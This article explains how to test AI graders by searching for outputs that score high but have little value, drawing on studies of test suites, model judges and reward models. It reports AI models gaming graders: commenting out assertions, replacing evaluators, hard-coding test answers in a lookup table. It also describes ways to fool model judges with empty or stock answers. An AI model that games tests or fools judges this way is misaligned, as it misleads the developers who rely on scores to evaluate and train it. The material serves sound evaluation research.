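# Testing AI graders by searching for outputs that score high and are worth little

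## Graders, scores and the outputs they get wrong

A grader is anything that turns an AI system's output into a score. Developers use graders to compare finished models and, during training, to decide which outputs a model should produce more often. Most graders are substitutes for a judgement that would be too expensive to collect every time, such as an experienced programmer's opinion of a piece of code. A grader can give top marks to code the programmer would reject, and anyone who trains or selects on the score then gets more code like it. Testing a grader means searching for such outputs and repairing the grader before developers rely on it heavily.

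### One coding task, from issue to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, consists of problems that people reported in open-source Python libraries. The model receives the issue, a written description of the bug, along with a copy of the code from before the fix. It edits the code and submits its edits as a patch. A program then runs the test suite, short checks that call the code and compare the result with the expected one. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a patch passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. A pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

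*Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in late 2025, describes a patch that OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote for a software issue. An assertion, a line that stops the program when some condition does not hold, failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion by commenting it out. The patch passed the tests and scored 1, even though the overlap remained and the program would no longer report it.

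The evaluator wanted the bug fixed, but the test suite measured whether the tests passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a similar benchmark, states that the two coincide when every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. An automated audit during the revision flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for faults including poorly set difficulty, tests that did not match the instructions, and openings for cheating. Even for the revised benchmark, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports successful attacks on the tests for 23 out of 100 tasks.

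### What each kind of grader works from

A test suite runs the code and grades it only on how it behaves on the tested inputs. The score doesn't reflect readability or failures on untested inputs. A suite may have only a few tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counted 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 105.4 in an extended version of the same tasks.

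In mathematics, the counterpart of a test suite is a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. It tends to make the opposite error, rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers such programs accept are right, but that on average they reject between 7% and 14% of right answers, often because of notation or formatting.

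A model judge is a language model used to grade outputs. It reads the output, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and can grade open-ended work that no fixed test covers, but it also accepts more bad outputs than a fixed test does. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judge of mathematics answers produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected). Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

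A rubric breaks the judgement into weighted criteria, and a person or a model judge marks each one as met or not met. The marks can be wrong. The criteria can be wrong too, and more accurate marking does not help with a quality they leave out. In a medical and scientific study from the same review, a weak judge's errors grew and a strong judge's did not, yet on 78.4% of prompts, judges working without the rubric still preferred the model from before training.

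Developers train a reward model on human preferences to predict how much people would like a response to a given prompt. The model outputs a score without reasons. *HARVE* (2026) lists the kinds of poor answers that can score high: legal arguments that cite invented cases or omit part of a legal test, fluent replies that get the facts wrong, and good answers to a different question.

Human raters use their own knowledge to judge an output. Anthropic treats their judgement as the gold standard but notes that it is slow and expensive. Experts can also disagree, for instance about whether a research summary is complete, and a rater who has five minutes to review a patch can judge only what they can check in that time.

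A grader's accuracy depends heavily on the grading protocol, which sets what information the grader gets, when it grades and how scores are combined. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) whose last message says it has booked a flight. A grader that reads only that message will pass the agent even if there is no reservation, which the grader could discover by checking the airline's database.

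### Measuring a model and making one

When an evaluator measures a finished model, a grading error distorts the score but doesn't change the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how researchers later added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly passed. Those patches had already counted in published comparisons between systems. NIST's *Background* adds that loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. However, evaluators can rerun a distorted comparison with better tests.

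In training, the score changes the model. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the policy (the model in training) produce several answers to the same prompt. The grader scores each one, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a hard coding task yields eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, and one is worthless but gets past the tests. The mean is 1/8, so the worthless attempt receives an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. The only attempt that the algorithm reinforces is the bad one, and the next group of eight is a little more likely to contain another like it.

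Whether a grader's errors build up during training depends on whether they are random or consistent. A grader that errs at random may reward a bad answer once and reject it the next time, so over many attempts the errors largely average out. A weak test, by contrast, accepts the same wrong program every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by planting faults in a grader for decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that this model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% under a clean grader.

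Egashira's group planted those faults by hand, and natural faults may have less effect. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 MBPP tasks twice, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the larger set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions ended within 0.2 points of each other, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 400 training steps. The model seems to have kept making the mistakes it already made rather than learning to seek out the weak tests. The tasks were short and the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave in a long training run. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does harm mainly when the policy can find and reproduce it, and that the error rate matters less.

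### Exploits and reward hacking

For a given task, write *s*(*y*) for the score that the grader gives to output *y*, and *v*(*y*) for the value that experts would place on it. Choose a high threshold *a* and a low threshold *b*. The output is an exploit if

*s*(*y*) ≥ *a* and *v*(*y*) ≤ *b*.

With a pass-or-fail grader, this reduces to *s* = 1 and *v* = 0, a false positive. Two thresholds keep small differences of opinion out of the count. For example, a patch that passes the tests but that a reviewer finds clumsy need not qualify. Someone has to set *b*, for example at "a maintainer would refuse this patch", and estimate *v*, since nobody can observe it directly.

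Graders also give some good outputs low scores, which is a fault in the grader but not an exploit. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Whether an output is an exploit depends only on the output. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the task, so it depends on how the score was raised. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, separates systems that satisfy the letter of a flawed reward from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and notes that the categories overlap. For graders, the useful distinction is between tampering with the grader and earning a high score with poor work.

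*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, gives clear examples of tampering. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, OpenAI's o3 wrote code that looked up the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

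Poor work that satisfies an intact grader looks quite different. Zhang checked all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from one model's training and confirmed that about 48% contained real bugs (the rest included cases where the stricter tests were at fault). The programs read as honest attempts and passed because three tests were too few to catch them.

An evaluator can stop models from tampering with a grader by putting it out of their reach. NIST found models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before it runs them. Such protection doesn't help when a wrong program passes weak tests. In that case, the grader needs better evidence of whether the program is correct.

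Reward hacking and exploits also don't always occur together. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden change to the tests as reward hacking, even when the agent went on to deliver correct code. Correct code is not an exploit, however the agent behaved. An honest bug that the tests miss is an exploit, even though no reward hacking took place. The paper's definition is natural for judging a model's conduct, but the output is what matters when judging a grader.

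### Cheating in NIST's own evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had a large store of transcripts, which record step by step what models did during tests. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the center's staff had language models search these transcripts using a rubric of known tricks for each benchmark. People then checked every successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, sorts the results into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it scores highly without doing the intended task.

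| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for solutions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

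A copied solution may be good code, so solution contamination need not produce an exploit in the sense above, but the score no longer reflects the model's own skill. Grader gaming is evidence of a flaw in the grader. The figure for CVE-Bench is high because on some tasks the scoring system checked whether a server had stopped responding, which can happen for many reasons besides the one the task was about.

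The averages hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the search found grader gaming in five of o4-mini's 498 tasks (1%) and in none of the other four models' tasks. Failed attempts at gaming were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tested tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved, and none ever guessed correctly.

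NIST judged these cases by the evaluator's intent and did not consider whether the model knew it was cheating, which is the right choice when the question is what a score measures. The figures come from 2025 models, and current rates differ widely. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported widespread cheating on security tasks in July 2026. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less.

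### Why high average agreement is not enough

It is tempting to read rates like 0.2% as a sign that the grader is nearly perfect. Suppose that one output in 200 is an exploit, that it outscores all honest work, and that grader and experts agree about everything else. They then agree on 99.5% of outputs. Now let a developer draw 200 independent outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N selection. The result is an exploit whenever the 200 contain at least one, and the probability of that is

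1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 10 draws the figure is about 5%, and with 1,000 it is above 99%. It rises, even though the grader is the same, because selection concentrates on the top of the score range, where all the errors are. An expert who checks 100 outputs at random has a 61% chance of seeing no exploits.

The assumption that exploits outscore honest work matters a great deal here. If the grader only passes or fails outputs, exploits tie with good work, and the chance that a randomly picked passing output is an exploit equals the exploits' share of passing outputs. Rare exploits are then most dangerous on tasks the model can hardly do. If one output in 200 is an exploit, the chance of picking one is about 1% when half of all outputs are honest passes, but 50% when only one in 200 is an honest pass.

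Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version in *Whether or Where?* (2026). If two graders' scores are equally informative everywhere except in the top fraction δ of outputs, the average quality of the outputs they pick by best-of-N selection can differ by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. With δ = 0.005 and N = 200, that factor is 63%, as in the example. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers using real reward models have observed that quality first rises and then falls as N grows.

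It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. In six of them, all in code generation, the work in the top eighth of scores was worse than average. The other 59 did not have this problem. For one of the six reward models, keeping the best-scoring of 32 programs gave correct code 17 percentage points less often than picking a program at random. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted where the problem occurred almost as well as a measure built for the purpose, so average agreement is still informative.

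A grader's accuracy seems less useful for predicting how well it will work in training. In *R-Align* (2026), the share of comparisons that a model judge got right was only weakly related to the quality of the models trained on its verdicts. A measure that also considered the judge's reasoning was much more closely related to that quality, with a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. In an arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the band of wrong answers that the grader accepted by cutting off one side. This lowered the grader's error rate at the start of training but made the trained model worse, probably because training now rewarded it for erring consistently in one direction.

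So an evaluator has to search for exploits. The evaluator first chooses a reference standard, a more trusted and more expensive judgement that stands in for *v*(*y*). Without one, nobody can tell which high scores are undeserved. The evaluator then looks for outputs that score high but fail by that standard, and works out why the grader accepted each one. The cause may be a missing test, a vague criterion, a judge influenced by style, or a scoring file the model can access. After repairing the grader, the evaluator searches again, because the new grader has new weak points. Some problems, such as code that is hard to change, appear only months later and need a separate assessment. Finally, the evaluator decides whether the grader is fit for its intended use. A grader that is good enough for a rough comparison of models may still be unsafe to train on.

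## Choosing the expert judgement that the grader is tested against

The reference standard that exposes an exploit can be the judgement of an expert who takes more time than the grader, or a fact that the grader never received. Shlegeris and Greenblatt (2023) proposed testing oversight processes in general by checking whether they approve outputs that the testers know, by other means, are bad.

Every reference standard has errors. Ideally they are rarer than the grader's and fall on different outputs, because a reference that shares the grader's errors can't reveal them. Careful expert review can take hours, and waiting for later outcomes can take months, so it makes sense to screen many outputs with a faster method and send the suspicious ones to experts.

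### Maintainers compared with tests

For a code change, the natural expert is a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from four versions of Anthropic's Claude and from OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

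The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from. They worked on GitHub, as they would with a real contribution, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember a merged patch or recognise the style of AI-written code.

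The maintainers' task differed from ordinary review in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old copies of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. With that rate counted as full marks, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, the three projects studied. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human about 50 minutes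 when judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

Maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality, and the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests got patches with only quality problems, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

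METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch in response to a reviewer's comments. The results therefore do not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and better prompting might have removed many of the problems. This caveat matters less for judging the tests, because patches that maintainers would have sent back still got full marks.

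The study has other limits that matter more. It used one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from 2025. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. The study is also weak evidence about the trend. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field at release.

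### Correcting for good work that reviewers reject

It may seem odd that maintainers rejected 32% of patches their own projects had merged. Most of these were near misses. On average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge, so much of the disagreement concerned the last few changes. METR treats the 68% as a ceiling set by noise. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected score is

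0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50.

If reviewers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, and they accept 34% of all patches, then half of the patches are good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula. Write *q*₁ for the share of good outputs that a judge accepts, *q*₀ for the share of bad outputs that it rejects, and *p* for the share of all outputs that it accepts. The estimated share of good outputs is then

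θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

METR's division applies when *q*₀ = 1, meaning that maintainers accept no bad patches. If they wrongly accepted 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would give 0.24 / 0.58, or about 41%.

Experts do let bad work through. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found no more than three of the nine errors. This makes *q*₀ = 1 look optimistic, although a reviewer who overlooks an error may still reject the paper. If *q*₀ is lower, METR's correction is too favourable to the models, and the real gap between tests and maintainers is larger.

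The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The correction is unreliable when the reference is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the reference is right 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two percentage points in *p* becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

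The correction applies to an average, so an evaluator cannot use it to identify which rejections were mistaken. If 50 of 100 patches are good, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and none of the bad ones, they will reject 66 patches, including 16 good ones. An evaluator who called every rejected patch an exploit would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

### When experts disagree

More reviewers help with this. If each one independently rejects 32% of good patches, two will both reject a given good patch about 10% of the time, and three will all reject it about 3% of the time. Real reviewers share habits and standards, so the gain will be smaller. METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and had only one maintainer for each of the other projects, so its results don't show whether a rejection reflects one person's taste or a standard that maintainers share.

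OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure with more reviewers, which OpenAI used to audit the tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task that an automatic filter had flagged. They formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automatic analysis. They had to support each label with concrete evidence, and they passed disagreements on for further review.

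The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while AI agents working in parallel judged 200 to be broken. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers called the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests let bad work pass, so an evaluator who relied on the agents alone would have missed many of the faults that matter most here.

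Known-good controls, like METR's 47 merged patches, show how often reviewers reject acceptable work. Known-bad controls are just as useful because they give an estimate of *q*₀. An evaluator should mix both kinds with the ordinary outputs without telling the reviewers.

Reviewers should also write down their reasons, since a second person can check a specific reason. If a reviewer writes "this fails on an empty list", anyone can settle the dispute by running that test. Two competent maintainers may never agree about a comment like "this is hard to follow", because there is no such test for it.

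For this reason an evaluator should count faults and matters of taste separately. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the company Cognition that makes a similar distinction. The maintainers who write its tasks spend more than 40 hours on each. They divide the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and non-blockers, such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the non-blockers affect the scores of the rest.

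It can be hard to tell a blocker from a matter of style. In one FrontierCode task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The program printed the right text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the other lines would still go to the error output. The benchmark treats this as a blocker. Another maintainer might call it a matter of style, so it helps to publish the list of blockers with the count.

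### Held-out tests

Tests that the agent never sees are a much cheaper reference. Someone has to write them, but after that they can check any number of outputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks around this idea, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification, an average of 59 visible tests and an average of 93 held-out tests. For a database, the visible tests check each type of query operation by itself, and the held-out tests combine several operations in one query. The measure is

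Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

A reference program passes both sets for every task, so the tests do not contradict each other.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The program it wrote only looked up these results, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher.

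Deliberate tricks of this sort were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code for separate features, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out pass rates tended to be larger on bigger tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only part of the variation in the gap.

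Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", which overstates what it measures. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision against a different set of tests, so it could not have been gaming SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from tests of whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, which the tests used during its development had never checked.

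So Δ is poor evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but good evidence of what the visible tests miss. When a program passes all of them and fails a held-out one, the evaluator knows which kind of test is missing. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for one database task, but for the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

Held-out tests can be too weak or too strict. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. An automatic auditor wrote new tests for each patch, and a new test counted only if the AI patch failed it and the human fix passed it. The new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. Some of these patches may have differed from the human fix only in ways the issue left open. In OpenAI's audit, a common fault was that tests enforced details the instructions never mentioned and so failed working code.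 Before relying on a held-out failure, an evaluator should check that the specification requires the behaviour being tested.

### Information the grader did not have

Held-out tests are one way to withhold a piece of evidence from a grader and then check whether its verdict still holds once that evidence is considered. In SWE-Proof, the withheld evidence is the human fix. An evaluator can test a model judge the same way by showing it only the patch.

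The evidence can also be a measurement closer to the real purpose. In an earlier study, included with the SpecBench paper, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The grader timed each program by itself. The researchers then measured the speed of a complete neural network training run that used the program. In 73.8% of cases, the program was faster when the grader timed it but did not speed up the training run.

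The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, but a small program can become faster without making a noticeable difference if it accounts for little of the total time. Withheld evidence takes little effort to use once it exists, but the typical error in judging by it is to reject work that is only different, or only unhelpful in one setting. Someone still has to examine why the two measurements disagree.

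### Panels of stronger models

Asking several strong models costs little, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such models' judgements are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

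The models tended to be wrong on the same items. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number is 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. These items are a hard test, since people often disagree about them too, but the effective number was also about two when the models had to pick the better of two answers.

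*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in rubric grading. One judging model had made 84 errors with confidence. When three other models answered the same questions, they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected by chance.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that different models catch surprisingly different errors in research papers. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. Each model overlooks some parts of a long paper, so pooling their complaints turns up more errors, but models voting on a single short question have much less room to differ. An evaluator can therefore use a panel to collect possible faults, but should not take its vote as proof. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its unanimous panel of three models as a stronger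 reference, but not as ground truth.

### Defects planted on purpose

An evaluator who plants an error in a good piece of work already knows where it is, so planted errors are a convenient way to estimate how much a grader or a reference misses. They still take some skill to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and its first attempt failed. Good errors required deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the study calculated its main measure. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual check of 40 planted errors found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

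A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted defect, so the evaluator also needs clean copies. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave its AI reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, credited a model judge only if it flagged the altered step but not the same step in its original form. Of 60 defects that misstated a rule or formula without changing a number, its four judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

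Planted defects tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds low-confidence answers. The system withheld 70–90% of answers with the kinds of planted error that a model judge had to spot, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the answering model had produced on its own. Even the higher figure overstates how well the system detected planted errors, since it also withheld at least a third of the same answers before the errors were added.

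Planted bugs can look natural. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two model judges could not reliably tell 700 planted bugs from 700 historical ones. But natural-looking bugs can still be easier to catch than the errors a model really makes, so an evaluator should report detection rates for both real errors and planted ones.

### Confirming a find automatically

A search for exploits may produce far more candidates than experts can read. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic ways of checking them. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with most of its tests and the program that runs them. The agents could edit everything in the folder, including the tests, and could write the expected answers into their code. To detect this, the researchers held back up to ten tests per problem, recorded changes to the test files,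 and had model judges read the problem and the final code. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

| Method | False alarms about cheating | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of 14 flagged programs were honest but slow or incomplete | At least 3 shortcut solutions that passed every test |
| Model judge (GPT-5) | 3 among 308 submissions | 2 programs written to match a faulty test |
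| Detection of edited test files | 5 cases where the agent deleted the tests after passing them | Any trick inside the solution itself |

Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, and they conclude that the model judge worked best and that held-out tests added little. But for someone testing a grader, the four honest but inadequate programs are exploits too, and the held-out tests correctly flagged them.

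The judge was most useful for the shortcut solutions. One program from Claude Code worked out small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that most large cases had that answer. If the tests contain few counterexamples, running more tests of the same kind won't expose such a program, but anyone who reads the code can see the problem. The judge's two misses occurred because it had not seen the tests, so code written to match a wrong test looked like an honest mistake.

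The evidence for the judge is thin because there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and the researchers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task, so any submission that passes them all must have cheated. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found model judges much less reliable on SWE-bench than on contest problems. In a large program, a judge would probably notice a table of stored answers like the one in SpecBench, but it could easily miss database features that fail only in combination.

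A sensible order is to run held-out tests first, then give a model judge all the tests and have it read the programs that pass. Experts can then focus on cases where the tests and the judge disagree. They should also review a random sample of the outputs that neither method flagged, because only this sample will show what both methods miss.

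## Constructing outputs to fool the grader

When exploits are rare, an expert who reads a random sample of outputs may not see any. An evaluator can build them on purpose instead. With *s*(*y*) again for the score and *v*(*y*) for the experts' value, the attacker's problem for a given prompt is to

minimise *v*(*y*) subject to *s*(*y*) ≥ *a*.

The solution is the worst output that still scores at least *a*. It is an exploit if its value is no higher than the low threshold *b*.

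A program can score thousands of candidates during a search, far more than experts can judge. One solution is to search only among outputs that are worthless by construction, such as answers with no content. Another is to replace *v* during the search with a grader that is easier to query, and show the experts only what the search finds.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a stand-in. They paired the reward model under attack (score *s*₁) with another reward model (score *s*₂) and looked for responses that

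maximise *s*₁(*y*) − λ*s*₂(*y*) subject to *s*₁(*y*) > *T*,

where *T* is the average score that an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt receive from the target, and λ is a weight above 1. With equal weights, the search can settle on a response that both models score highly and the target scores a little higher, which is no exploit. Without the threshold, it can settle on a response that both models score low. In a test with simulated preferences, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts. A version with equal weights succeeded on 16%, and a version without the threshold on none.

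Because the search uses a second reward model as a stand-in, it misses bad responses that both models overrate. It can also wrongly flag a good response as an exploit if the second model underrates it, so someone still has to check the results.

The main methods, roughly from cheap to costly, differ in the access they need:

| Method | What the attacker needs | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
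| Empty or irrelevant answers written by hand | Score only | Judges that approve without checking for an answer |
| Attacker model shown the rubric | Rubric text and score | Missing or vague criteria |
| Sampling many outputs and reading the top scorers | Score only | Mistakes the policy already makes |
| Search over a judge's token probabilities | The judge's internal probabilities | Short strings that tip a yes-or-no verdict |
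| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Score, a great many queries, computing power | Extreme weaknesses, including text no person would write |

### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit by accident. While they were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, as the judge, the trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only a phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, and the judge marked these answers correct.

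The researchers then put together ten answers of this sort. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock phrases, in four languages, that announce a solution without giving one. They submitted each answer to a range of judges on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general reasoning. The judges also saw the question and the correct answer. Since none of the ten answers contained a solution, every approval was an error, and the researchers could measure false positives without experts.

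| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one set of questions. The last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of answers labeled by humans. GPT-o1 and Qwen2.5-72B are almost equally accurate on it, but Qwen approves empty answers eleven times as often, a difference that someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss.

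Larger judges did not reliably make fewer of these errors. Among the Qwen models that could judge at all well, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters made the fewest, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for the largest Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

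When Qwen2.5-72B judged responses with only the correct answer and not the question, the rate at which it was fooled fell from 87.6% to zero on arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. When it could see the arithmetic question, the judge may have been solving the problem itself and then approving its own solution.

Testers can start with a list of ten answers and extend it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues searched for phrases close in meaning to the ones they had and found more that worked, including one that GPT-4o approved on 16.1% of arithmetic problems. The judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the test is easy enough to repeat on every new judge.

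### Asking a model to find the gaps

An attacker model that can read the rubric can target what earns points. If a rubric for summaries of clinical trials gives credit for stating the number of patients, naming the main outcome and mentioning a limitation, the attacker can write a summary that does all three but falsely reports that the drug worked. The evaluator should also make the attacker name the defect. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026), for instance, counts an attack only if the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect. Attacks of this kind are good at finding criteria that are missing or too loosely worded.

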